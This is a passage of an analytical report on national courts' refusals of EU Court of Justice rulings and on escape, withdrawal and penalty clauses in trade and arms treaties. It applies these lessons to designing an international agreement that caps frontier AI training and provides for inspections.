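In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a large programme to buy government bonds from investors and so raise inflation toward its target of just below 2 percent. By November 2019 the programme had reached about €2.1 trillion. More than 1,700 people joined complaints against it in Germany, according to the full judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that the ECB was financing governments, which the EU treaties forbid, and that it had strayed from monetary policy, which is its task, into economic policy, which mostly belongs to the member states.

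The Constitutional Court followed *Honeywell* and referred the questions to the ECJ in July 2017, and the ECJ upheld the programme in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018. It gave the ECB broad discretion and asked only whether the bank had made a manifest error in judging the programme proportionate, meaning no more burdensome than its aim justified.

On 5 May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow this ruling, by seven votes to one according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court questions proportionality of quantitative easing*. The court explains its reasoning in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). Buying bonds on this scale lowers governments' borrowing costs, reduces the return on savings and keeps failing companies alive. The judges argued that a proportionality test that ignores such effects can't show where monetary policy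 ends, so the ECB could gradually widen its own powers. They called the ECJ's review "not comprehensible" and therefore ultra vires. They then reviewed the ECB's decisions themselves and found no evidence that the bank had weighed the effects.

The Bundesbank could keep taking part for up to three months. After that it had to stop unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that it had done the weighing. The judges found that nobody had shown the purchases to be proportionate, but they did not find them disproportionate. On the ban on financing governments, they accepted the ECJ's answer despite considerable doubts, because they saw no manifest violation.

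The critics' best point against this judgment is that the alleged error is hard to call "manifest". The ECJ's Grand Chamber had reviewed the same programme and found no error, and courts in different legal traditions apply proportionality differently. If a disagreement about the intensity of review counts as a manifest breach, *Honeywell* restrains a court less than it appeared to in 2010. The ECJ responded on 8 May by restating that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law. Two days later, the president of the European Commission added that the ECJ has the final word on EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

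The ECB could not take orders from a German court without giving up its independence, but the Bundesbank could not ignore the court's judgment. To get around this conflict, the ECB's Governing Council discussed the programme's side effects at its regular meeting in June 2020 and published an account of the discussion. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass unpublished documents to the German finance ministry and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag voted that the ECB had met the court's demand, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases without interruption. Some of the complainants asked the Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment, but it refused on 29 April 2021.

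The Commission opened infringement proceedings, its procedure against states that break EU law, in June 2021. It said it wanted to influence the future practice of the German Constitutional Court and send a message to the highest courts of other states. It closed the case on 2 December, after the German government had affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to use all means at its disposal to prevent a repetition. Nagy points out that this promise could achieve little, because the government can't bind the Constitutional Court, which never withdrew its ruling. He thinks the Commission chose to keep the legal order working rather than settle the principle.

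### Refusals in other countries

The German ruling was the most prominent refusal but not the earliest.

| Court and year | What it refused to follow | Whether it had asked the ECJ itself |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Constitutional Court, 2012 | A ruling against a pension supplement reserved for Czech citizens | No |
| Danish Supreme Court, 2016 | A ruling that an unwritten ban on age discrimination overrides a statute | Yes |
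| German Federal Constitutional Court, 2020 | A ruling upholding the ECB's bond purchases | Yes |
| Romanian Constitutional Court, 2021 | A ruling that judges must apply Commission recommendations over national law | No |
| Polish Constitutional Tribunal, 2021 | Treaty articles, as the ECJ interprets them, on the independence of judges | No |

The Czech dispute arose from the division of Czechoslovakia. Some Czechs who had worked for employers based in Slovakia received lower Slovak pensions, and the Czech Constitutional Court ordered a supplement for them. The ECJ held in 2011 that reserving the supplement for Czech citizens was discrimination. On 31 January 2012 the Constitutional Court became the first national court to declare an ECJ judgment ultra vires. In its view, the ECJ had treated a problem left over from a dissolved state as an ordinary cross-border case.

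The Danish case concerned the *Mangold* principle, which the German court had accepted in *Honeywell*. Danish law denied severance pay to workers who could claim an old-age pension. The Supreme Court held that Denmark's EU accession act did not give such unwritten principles priority over a Danish statute. Nagy thinks the Czech and Danish refusals drew less attention because neither subject seriously threatened anyone's sovereignty.

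Romania joined the EU in 2007 with weak courts and widespread corruption, and agreed to let the Commission monitor its progress. The Commission later criticised Romanian laws that exposed judges to harsher disciplinary action. On 18 May 2021 the ECJ condemned parts of those laws. In Nagy's reading, it also held that the Commission's recommendations were in effect binding. Three weeks later the Romanian Constitutional Court told judges not to apply the recommendations over national law. Nagy agrees with the ECJ that the laws harmed judicial independence, but finds it illogical to turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The ECJ repeated its position that December.

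The Polish dispute began with appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal. At the end of 2015 a new parliament, led by the right-wing Law and Justice party, elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The Tribunal found this unconstitutional, but the president swore the three in anyway. Over the following years the ECJ ruled against several of the government's reforms of other courts. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki then asked the Tribunal to review the EU treaties against the Polish constitution. On 7 October 2021, in case K 3/21, the Tribunal held that central articles of the Treaty on European Union, as the ECJ interprets them, were incompatible with the constitution. It also barred Polish judges from using EU law to check whether other judges had been properly appointed.

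The German court had rejected one ECJ judgment and asked for an explanation that the ECB could give. The Polish Tribunal rejected the ECJ's whole line of case law on judicial independence, and the EU could have satisfied it only by abandoning that case law.

In September 2025 Slovakia's parliament amended the constitution to declare that the country keeps its sovereignty in matters of national identity, including family, marriage, public morality, culture and language. The amendment also recognised only two sexes. The Commission opened infringement proceedings that November. Parliament deliberately left the sovereignty clause open-ended, and wrote it before any particular EU act had given legislators cause to object.

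### Commission v Poland

The Commission took the Polish rulings to the ECJ in July 2023, in case C-448/23, while Morawiecki was still prime minister. That December he was replaced by Donald Tusk, who wanted to repair relations with the EU. Tusk's government withdrew Poland's defence and accepted the Commission's complaints, as Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* recounts. The ECJ ruled anyway, on 18 December 2025, and found against Poland on every point.

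The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) summarises the judgment's two main holdings. The ECJ held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court because of the irregular appointments of three judges in 2015 and of its president in 2016. This concerns only Poland. The ECJ also held that no national court may decide for itself how far the EU's powers extend. A court with doubts must raise them in a preliminary reference and accept the answer. This applies to courts in every member state, including Germany. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads it as ruling out both ultra vires and identity review as grounds for overriding EU law.

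Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, welcome the finding on independence but ask whether the ECJ should have treated the rulings of such a body as serious legal arguments. If the Tribunal was not a court, its rulings are poor evidence of how courts use reserved review, though good evidence of how governments use it.

The judgment has not ended the dispute. *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that the Tribunal said the judgment rested on a false premise, the primacy of EU law. On 10 September 2026 the Tribunal again ruled on the limits of the ECJ's powers, and the headline of Wprost's *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE* (2026) quotes the phrase that no Polish court is bound.

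Meanwhile the Tusk government has refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, citing the European courts' findings against it. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, reports that parliament elected eight new judges between March and September 2026. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in five of them, so they took their oaths in parliament. At the end of October one of the five, with the government's backing, suspended the Tribunal's president for a month and took over, and the new judges entered the building under police escort. The government describes this as repairing a captured institution, while its opponents call it a coup. Szczerbiak fears a lasting division in which people accept or reject a court's authority according to their party.

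The Commission supported the parliament's right to appoint the judges, as Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026) reported on 1 November. By 4 December there was a plan in Warsaw to reform the Tribunal and clear 1,200 cases, according to Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026).

The Commission could ask the ECJ to fine Poland if it fails to comply, but the government that would pay already agrees with the judgment. Diritti Comparati describes the decision as awkward for the Commission to handle. An AI inspectorate could face the same difficulty, because a willing government may be unable to make its constitutional court give way, and penalties against the state would then fall on the people trying to comply.

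### Article 4(2) and national security

Both sides can cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It requires the EU to respect the equality of the member states, their national identities as expressed in their political and constitutional structures, and their essential functions. It also provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

Constitutional courts and governments have read the words on identity as permission to refuse EU obligations. Cenevska, a legal scholar in Skopje, finds that institutions in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic have used the clause as a potential or actual shield, as Cenevska puts it. In *Commission v Poland* the ECJ rejected this reading outright. Article 4(2) binds the EU's institutions, so a state that thinks they have ignored its identity can bring the argument to the ECJ, but it can't exempt itself. It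 also can't use its identity to avoid the EU's founding values, including independent courts.

In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reserved a power over national security without using it. French law required telephone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications for a year so that police and intelligence services could consult it. In October 2020 the ECJ ruled that states could order such general retention only against a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. The French government had asked the Conseil d'État to find that the ECJ had exceeded its powers.

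The Conseil d'État refused to carry out ultra vires review. It held that the French constitution remains the supreme law in France and protects the nation's fundamental interests, the prevention of terrorism, and the search for offenders. If applying an ECJ ruling would leave one of these without effective protection, and EU law offered no equivalent protection, French judges would have to set the EU rule aside to that extent. This applies the logic of *Solange* to security, where the individual usually wants the EU rule to prevail.

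The judges stated the reserve but found that they didn't need it. France faced a serious terrorist threat, so the ECJ's own exception allowed general data retention for the time being, provided the government reviewed the threat regularly. The judges ordered changes to the rules within six months. They also allowed investigators of serious crime to use data that companies kept for security reasons, a practice the ECJ rejected a year later in an Irish case. The French court had avoided refusing to apply EU law partly by reading the exception generously.

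The French approach is more relevant to frontier AI than the German one, because a government asked to open a data centre is more likely to object on grounds of security than proportionality. An AI inspectorate would also find the French test hard to pass. A judge can compare EU rules on terrorism and policing with French ones, but an inspectorate would have no security services of its own and could not easily offer a state equivalent protection for its military secrets.

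### Telling principled refusals from abusive ones

Defenders of reserved review reply that the critics treat very different courts alike. A two-part article on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) argues that ultra vires review protects democracy because parliaments agreed to transfer only particular powers. Its second part adds that conferral is itself a rule of EU law, so a national court that enforces it upholds the treaties. The German court argued similarly in 2020 that if the states gave up all review, EU institutions could in effect amend the treaties by interpreting them.

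The cases suggest some working tests for a refusal, namely whether the court is independent, put its question to the ECJ first, objected to a particular act, and named a remedy that the EU can supply. Germany's 2020 ruling meets these tests. Poland's 2021 ruling, which a tribunal made at the prime minister's request and which rejected the treaty's basic terms, fails them. The other refusals fall in between. The Danish court referred its question and kept its objection narrow, but only the Danish parliament could remove the obstacle. The Czech court objected to a single judgment, but did so during a long quarrel with another Czech court. Romania's judges had a fair complaint about the ECJ's reasoning, but their ruling protected laws that weakened other judges.

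In one Italian dispute, the tests worked as their defenders hope. In *Taricco* (2015) the ECJ told Italian courts to ignore time limits on prosecuting serious VAT fraud when those limits let too many offenders escape punishment. Italy's Constitutional Court doubted that judges could do this without violating the principle that criminal law must be clear and foreseeable. It referred the question back and hinted that it might refuse to comply. In December 2017 the ECJ revised its position and allowed Italian judges to keep the time limits where dropping them would breach that principle. Nagy adds that no constitutional court has refused to follow an ECJ judgment for violating nationally protected fundamental rights.

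Critics reply that somebody has to apply the tests. The Polish Tribunal insisted that it was a proper constitutional court defending a proper constitution, and European judges took years to rule otherwise. Alter wants more pressure of the *Solange* kind but also worries about how the politics of judicial appointments drives constitutional review. A rule that allows only independent courts to refuse would need an outside body to judge independence, and the refusing state would probably dispute that body's authority too.

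### Copying or similar politics

The Commission feared that the German ruling would set a precedent, and Romania and Poland followed within seventeen months. The constitutional courts of these three countries, which have about a third of the EU's population, each blocked an ECJ ruling. But the Czech and Danish courts had refused to follow the ECJ before the German court did, and the Polish Tribunal had already denied in 2005 and 2010 that EU law stands above the Polish constitution. Romania's court was responding to an ECJ judgment issued three weeks earlier, and Morawiecki's request to the Tribunal followed a series of ECJ decisions against his reforms. Nagy attributes the refusals to a shared belief that the ECJ increasingly makes policy, but thinks the national courts may not have been conscious of acting together.

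The evidence that people borrowed the arguments is clearer. In 2016, Hungary's Constitutional Court surveyed foreign rulings, including German ones, when it claimed its own powers of ultra vires and identity review. Days after the German judgment of May 2020, Morawiecki called it one of the most important in the history of the EU. In October 2021 he defended K 3/21 before the European Parliament by quoting French, Danish and German courts. But courts that borrow the doctrine don't always refuse to comply with EU rulings. That year, the Hungarian government asked its Constitutional Court whether the country had to carry out an ECJ ruling on asylum, and the court declined to review the ruling.

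The Polish government had its own reasons to escape the ECJ's rulings on judges and would probably have tried to without the German example. But the example made its defence easier to present abroad and exposed the Commission to the charge that it treated Germany more gently. The EU could still penalise Poland. In October 2021 the ECJ ordered it to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order on the disciplining of judges, and the Commission deducted the unpaid sums from Poland's EU funds. An AI inspectorate with no money to withhold would have to rely on the other parties to impose penalties, and some of them might have reservations of their own to protect.

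## The case for reservations with limits written into the treaty

The German and Polish courts each decided for themselves when to refuse an EU ruling, on what grounds and for how long. Scholars of treaty design think negotiators can settle these questions in advance. They study clauses that let a government step out of an obligation, sometimes only temporarily, and argue that such a clause can either help a treaty survive or make it meaningless. Five limits largely determine which happens.

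| Limit | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the refusal | The state that refuses | A panel that all parties accept |
| On what grounds | "Essential interests" | A constitutional rule the state named on joining |
| For how long | Until the state changes its mind | A fixed period, with a wait before the next use |
| At what price | None | Compensation, or the loss of some benefit |
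| What the state does instead | Nothing | Answers the inspectors' question another way |

The agreement could have let Norland refuse a home search for lack of a warrant, provided that a panel confirmed the legal obstacle within a week, the police sealed the laptop in the meantime, and Norland paid the inspectorate for the delay. The engineer's case would then have done the other parties very little harm, and Norland would have kept to the agreement. If the clause had excused any refusal that a national constitution required, without these conditions, Norland could have closed every private home to inspectors for good, and developers would soon have started keeping their laptops at home.

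One limit can partly replace another. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews evidence that governments trade flexible devices off against each other, so a treaty that is easy to leave has less need for detailed exceptions. A time limit can also partly replace review by a judge. Under WTO rules, a government that has protected an industry against a surge of imports must wait before protecting that industry again. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study agreements whose members have private information about the political pressure they face. The wait discourages a government from exaggerating that pressure, because if it uses its escape in a mild year, it won't have it in a bad one.

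Drafting the grounds is harder, especially for a technology that changes quickly. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021) argues that trying to remove all ambiguity can make a treaty harder to apply to new technologies, although some kinds of open wording lead to disputes.

### Why governments want an escape that costs something

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade before the WTO, had surprisingly weak penalties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, restates an explanation he developed with David Rocke. The politicians who signed expected free trade to benefit them in most years, but they knew that in a severe recession, industries hurt by imports might demand protection so forcefully that refusing would do them serious political harm. They couldn't say in advance when this would happen, and they feared that rival governments would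 exploit a clause allowing violations on demand. So they chose penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to let a government break the rules in an extreme year.

The argument uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states do better if both comply than if neither does, but each does better still if it cheats while the other complies. The threat of retaliation in later years deters cheating. In Downs and Rocke's version the retaliation lasts for a limited time, and governments that are unsure about their own future politics prefer it to be short. Short punishments make it easier to recover from a bad year, but they also deter cheating less, so the states can sustain less cooperation.

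Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, looked for a way to avoid this loss. In their model, two governments set trade barriers year after year. Each year a shock, such as a sudden rise in imports, changes how hard local firms press for protection. Each government sees only its own shock, and neither can foresee later ones. A government can comply, break the treaty, or use an escape clause, which allows protection for that year in return for a penalty.

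In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade treaties, a government can use an escape clause if it accepts a penalty. It complies when the penalty exceeds its gain from protection. When the gain is larger, it escapes, accepts the penalty, and returns to the rules the following year. If the penalty is too high, a government under heavy pressure breaks the treaty outright, the other side retaliates permanently, and cooperation ends. If the penalty is too low, governments escape so often that the treaty changes little. Rosendorff and Milner prove that two identical governments bargaining in advance would choose a penalty that avoids a breakdown, and that both would do at least as well as under a treaty without the clause. They add that the treaty is easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can later escape.

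When a treaty penalises one escape more than others, governments turn to the others, as the GATT's history illustrates. Exporters could demand compensation or retaliate when a government used the main escape clause, Article XIX, and governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the anti-dumping rules, which carried no such penalty, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Negotiators eventually made Article XIX easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years. If an AI agreement penalised governments for refusing a search on constitutional grounds but not on security grounds, they would soon cite security for most refusals.

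### A worked example

Suppose that two states each gain 4 a year when both comply with a treaty. Each state has a bad year one year in five, when complying leaves it worse off by a further 10. Escaping its obligations makes a state better off by 3 in an ordinary year and by 13 in a bad one, and makes its partner worse off by 5.

Under a rigid treaty both states always comply, so each averages 4 − (0.2 × 10) = 2. With a free escape, each state escapes every year because escaping always saves it something. Each then gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 in an ordinary year and 4 − 10 + 13 − 5 = 2 in a bad year.

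Suppose that a state must pay its partner 6 each time it escapes. Paying 6 is worthwhile to save 13 but not to save 3, so the state escapes only in bad years. Its average is then 4 + (0.2 × 3) − (0.2 × 5) = 3.6. The payments cancel out over time because each state pays as often as it receives, so any price between 3 and 13 gives the same average. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, by contrast, the price is simply a loss to the state that escapes. A price of 6 would then reduce the average to 2.4, and any price above 8 would make the clause worse than the rigid treaty.

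The rigid treaty's value of 2 depends on states complying in bad years, when breaking the treaty would save them 13. They have little reason to comply, because a state that destroyed the treaty would lose nothing in later years. Having no treaty is the same as having one that both sides escape every year, which is also worth 2. The treaty with a priced escape is worth 1.6 a year more than no treaty, so a state that refused to pay would risk losing that gain.

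The comparison changes if each escape does more damage to the partner.

| Partner's loss from each escape | 5 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid treaty, if both comply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Free escape | 2 | −6 | −13 |
| Priced escape, used in bad years | 3.6 | 2 | 0.6 |

When the partner's loss is above 13, the partner loses more from each use of the escape than the user saves, and the priced escape does worse than the rigid treaty. Losses this large are unusual in trade, but a hidden training run that produced a dangerous model might cause one, and no payment could make up for irreversible harm. Rigid rules also become easier to sustain as the stakes rise, because the states have more to lose if the treaty collapses. With a loss of 20, having no treaty is worth −13.

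Negotiators could tie the penalty for using an escape clause to the partner's loss. If the penalty were 20, no government would use the clause to save 13. But somebody would have to estimate the loss in advance, and governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. It would be simpler to set different rules for different obligations. Norland's delay in handing over a sealed laptop does little damage, so the agreement could allow it with a penalty. A training run above the cap might do a great deal of damage, so the agreement could rule out exceptions to the cap.

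### Deep commitments and uncertain gains

Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, explains why a cap without an escape might be hard to keep. Depth is how much cooperation a treaty requires, and rigidity is how little room it leaves to deviate. In her model, greater depth makes full compliance less likely and the regime less likely to survive. Greater rigidity makes full compliance more likely but the regime less stable. She therefore expects negotiators to make deep agreements flexible and shallow ones rigid. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, find broadly this pattern in trade agreements. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016), in *Does Institutional Design Matter*, find that unrestricted escape clauses weaken trade agreements and moderately restricted clauses strengthen them.

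An AI agreement that capped training runs and opened data centres to foreign inspectors would be deep. If the effects of a single breach could be irreversible, the agreement would also need to be rigid. In Johns's model, deep and rigid agreements are the least stable. But flexibility has a drawback too. A model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* implies that the best initial level of cooperation is lower when states may later leave for good.

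Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that the less states know at the start about who will gain from an agreement, the more they want one that expires and that they can renegotiate after learning from experience. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The same approach seems to suit frontier AI, since nobody knows which countries a cap would hurt most. But Koremenos also shows that renegotiation is less useful when outside events make it hard to see what the agreement itself has done. If AI accidents fell in the third year of a cap, the cause might be the cap or better safety research. Agreements can also break up as the parties learn from experience. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one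 side, where the parties learn which side only as disputes arise and either can leave at any time.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Arms control treaties seldom let states suspend their obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles contain no such clause, though some allow withdrawal. They suggest that domestic pressure is more predictable in arms control, because the public is less involved and the military often helps to negotiate. Domestic pressure over frontier AI looks more like that over trade. Companies with large investments and many customers would lobby against the limits, and nobody can predict how strongly.

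The usual arms control clause lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give notice and explain its reasons, but as Helfer points out, these treaties generally leave it to judge whether those reasons are good enough. The clause therefore limits the grounds for withdrawal only on paper, and a state that leaves faces no penalty and need not offer anything in place of the commitments it drops.

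The United States used the withdrawal clause in December 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty, saying it prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia objected but could not stop it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed the decision just before it took effect, and withdrew again in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, although many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal and the United States regards it as violating the treaty.

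Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. After American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a serious national demand, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV on 15 November. In September, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had said that the government had not decided and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to IANS's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026).

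States have temporarily stopped taking part in treaties that do not provide for it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, alleging American violations. The treaty, which has since expired, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension.

There is little sign in these cases that the words "extraordinary events" restrained any state. Still, few states use such clauses, and withdrawals from treaties in general are uncommon but not extremely rare. Among 5,416 multilateral treaties, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, which affected only 191 of the treaties.

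A waiting period can restrain a government more effectively than a list of grounds. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets parties give notice of withdrawal only after three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year later. According to a 2017 talk announcement, Koremenos suggested that these terms might preserve cooperation through Donald Trump's time in office (UC Santa Barbara 2017). The United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election, and it rejoined within four months. The terms could not make his government pursue its climate targets in the meantime. They also delayed withdrawal less after his return in 2025, because the three years had passed and only the one-year notice remained.

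### An exit clause designed for AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) applies this history to a cap on training compute agreed by NATO members and China. The paper assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. It surveys eight agreements: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. An AI agreement would need such conditions, since keeping the cap after the danger had passed would mean forgoing large benefits.

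Finke ranks four qualities that a condition for relaxing the cap should have. The most important is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, followed by preservation of sovereignty, verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the condition holds), and precedent. The ranking depends mainly on the assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they also expect it to bring large economic gains. If they feared AI more, sovereignty would matter less to them.

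Sovereignty ranks so high partly because Finke expects a state that keeps too little of it to be more likely to violate the agreement. A state that thinks its assessment of AI may change will want a lawful way out, and without one it may cheat. Rosendorff and Milner make a similar point about escape clauses that are too burdensome to use. Finke's argument is plausible, but Finke does not test it.

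Withdrawal for extraordinary events scores poorly on Finke's scale for accuracy and verifiability but well for sovereignty. The paper recommends it anyway, with four months' notice. It bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the cap before the outsider catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, though the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one was 12 months. Four months is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined.

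The calculation protects the state that leaves, but the states that stay would want a longer warning, because a departing government could spend the four months buying chips and preparing its training run, then start as soon as the notice expired. Construction times may also fall. Finke acknowledges that the figure depends on the parties being unable to reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, so better monitoring of chips could justify a longer notice period.

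Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Finke cites the disputes over the NPT and ABM exits and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922. The naval example gives weak support, because the treaty only ruled out exit until the end of 1936, with two years' notice required. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to leave at the first opportunity, and several parties had already violated the treaty in spirit or outright.

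The recommended agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which states could safely raise the cap. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This follows Koremenos's advice for agreements made under uncertainty, though the restrictions would apply from the start.

### Collecting the price from a great power

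All of these designs face the objection that nobody can make the United States or China pay. No inspectorate will have funds to withhold from either country, whereas the EU had funds it could withhold from Poland.

Rosendorff and Milner answer that nobody has to collect the payment. In their model, a state pays because it wants the others to keep cooperating, and the international body only checks the payment and informs the rest. In the worked example, the treaty with a priced escape is worth 1.6 a year more than no treaty, so a government that values each year at 80 percent of the one before would pay up to 1.6 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 6.4 to preserve it. A government that expected an AI breakthrough to give it a lasting lead within a year or two would care far less about future cooperation and might pay nothing.

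The GATT's experience also counts against the theory. Helfer, drawing on work by Krzysztof Pelc, reports that compensation and retaliation over the escape clause declined until they hardly mattered. Governments instead had to prove that they met set criteria, and other members could challenge them, as they did in the WTO when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. Review by judges had largely replaced compensation and retaliation, but it is little help if a great power refuses to accept it, as great powers often do when they invoke national security.

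Downs takes a broader view of punishment, in which states can also withhold loans or technology, or shut a violator out of other agreements. He warns that this becomes harder as membership grows, because each state has less reason to take on the burden of punishing, and harder still when the violator still benefits from everyone else's restraint. An AI agreement would have few essential members, and suppliers can withhold advanced chips. But most of the suppliers are in Taiwan and countries allied with the United States, so this penalty would threaten China much more than the United States.

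The parties could also collect the price of an escape in advance. The Frankfurt grain trader in the maize case had already paid its deposit, so nobody had to extract the money from it. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise place money in escrow, or put some of their chips under joint seal, and forfeit them on terms fixed beforehand. They would have to agree on the amount while none of them knew who would need the escape first. A sum large enough to deter the United States could be beyond Norland's means, so deposits would have to vary with each state's wealth and computing power. Rosendorff and Milner prove that governments will agree on a price, but their proof covers only identical states. They expect a government that can resist its lobbies to want a higher price than one that cannot.

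## Whether opt-outs bring states into binding agreements

Consequences for refusals affect only states that have joined, and a common argument for allowing refusals is that more states will then join. Norland's parliament might reject an agreement that let inspectors enter homes without a warrant, but accept one that let Norland's judges insist on a warrant. Inspectors would occasionally be unable to examine a laptop kept in a home, but they would gain access to every data centre in the country. Sceptics reply that Norland might have signed without the opt-out, or might have signed because the agreement required so little of it.

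Theory alone can't settle whether opt-outs bring states into binding agreements. Helfer compares a right to leave a treaty to an insurance policy that encourages more states to ratify and to accept greater commitments, but he adds that a state has less reason to invest in compliance if it fears its partners will leave. Negotiators can also attract reluctant governments with technical help or side payments, or begin with a smaller group that already agrees.

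### Antidumping laws and the WTO

The best direct evidence comes from trade. WTO members may put extra duties on goods that foreign firms "dump", which usually means selling them for less than they charge at home. A government can use this right only if its national law provides a procedure for investigating complaints. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that states with such a procedure were significantly more likely to join the WTO than states without one. These states also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

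The finding on the tariffs countries actually charge is the most useful of these. A WTO member promises a maximum tariff and often charges less, so a government can make a promise without changing what it charges. A lower tariff at the border is harder to dismiss.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because joining the WTO also makes a state more likely to adopt an antidumping law, so part of the association runs the other way, and because the states that join and make commitments are not a random group. Kucik and Reinhardt modelled both problems, and the association remained. But these corrections rest on assumptions that data can't fully check. For example, a government that has already decided to open its economy may set up an antidumping office because it expects complaints from its industries, and the office then looks like the cause of the decision.

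*Does Antidumping Use Contribute to Trade Liberalization?* (Moore and Zanardi, 2006) used data on 35 countries to test the related claim that antidumping duties act as a safety valve and so help governments cut tariffs. The 2009 published version, which covered developing countries, found no evidence for this. The two findings are compatible, because the option of using antidumping duties may draw states into the WTO even if using it does not lead to further liberalisation.

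Baccini and colleagues studied a wider sample of 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and found that deeper agreements tend to be more flexible. This flexibility included both transitional arrangements and permanent safety valves, and the deeper agreements also put more limits on its use. The pattern is consistent with governments accepting deeper commitments when they can escape them. But the sample includes only signed agreements, so it leaves out talks that failed for lack of an escape clause. It also can't show how deep any agreement would have been without one.

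These results apply only partly to frontier AI. An antidumping duty covers particular products, other members can challenge it at the WTO, and most of the damage ends when the government lifts it. Norland's warrant rule could have similar features if a panel reviewed each refusal. An exemption for all training runs sponsored by a defence ministry would have none of these features.

### Who attaches reservations to human rights treaties

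Lawyers have long disagreed about whether reservations to human rights treaties come from governments that take the treaties seriously or from governments that want to evade them. In *Qualified Ratification*, Neumayer (2007) tested these views on six core human rights treaties, counting understandings and declarations along with formal reservations. He found that liberal democracies have more reservations than other countries, as we would expect if reservations were a sign of serious commitment.

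The political scientist Daniel Hill is more critical of reservations. In *Avoiding Obligation* he argues that governments use them to escape obligations that would make a difference, which depends on what domestic law already requires and whether domestic courts are likely to enforce the treaty. McKibben and Western similarly argue in *‘Reserved Ratification’* that leaders ratify treaties that conflict with their own policies and add reservations to prevent the domestic challenges they expect.

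Neumayer's result fits this reading too. Norland's government knows that its judges will enforce what it ratifies, so it reads the text closely and excludes whatever it doesn't intend to do. A dictatorship with obedient judges can ratify the same text without reservations and ignore it. Counting reservations therefore doesn't distinguish a government that takes its obligations seriously from one that avoids the inconvenient ones, and the same government may do both. For an AI inspectorate, Norland's ratification with several reservations could be worth more than the dictatorship's unreserved one.

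Neumayer's data also bear only indirectly on whether opt-outs persuade states to join. He compared the reservations of states that had become parties, so his finding concerns how states behave once they have decided to join. McKibben and Western address the question more directly by explaining why a government would ratify a treaty it partly disagrees with. On their account, though, ratification has the least effect on the points where the government and the treaty conflict.

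### How often states leave

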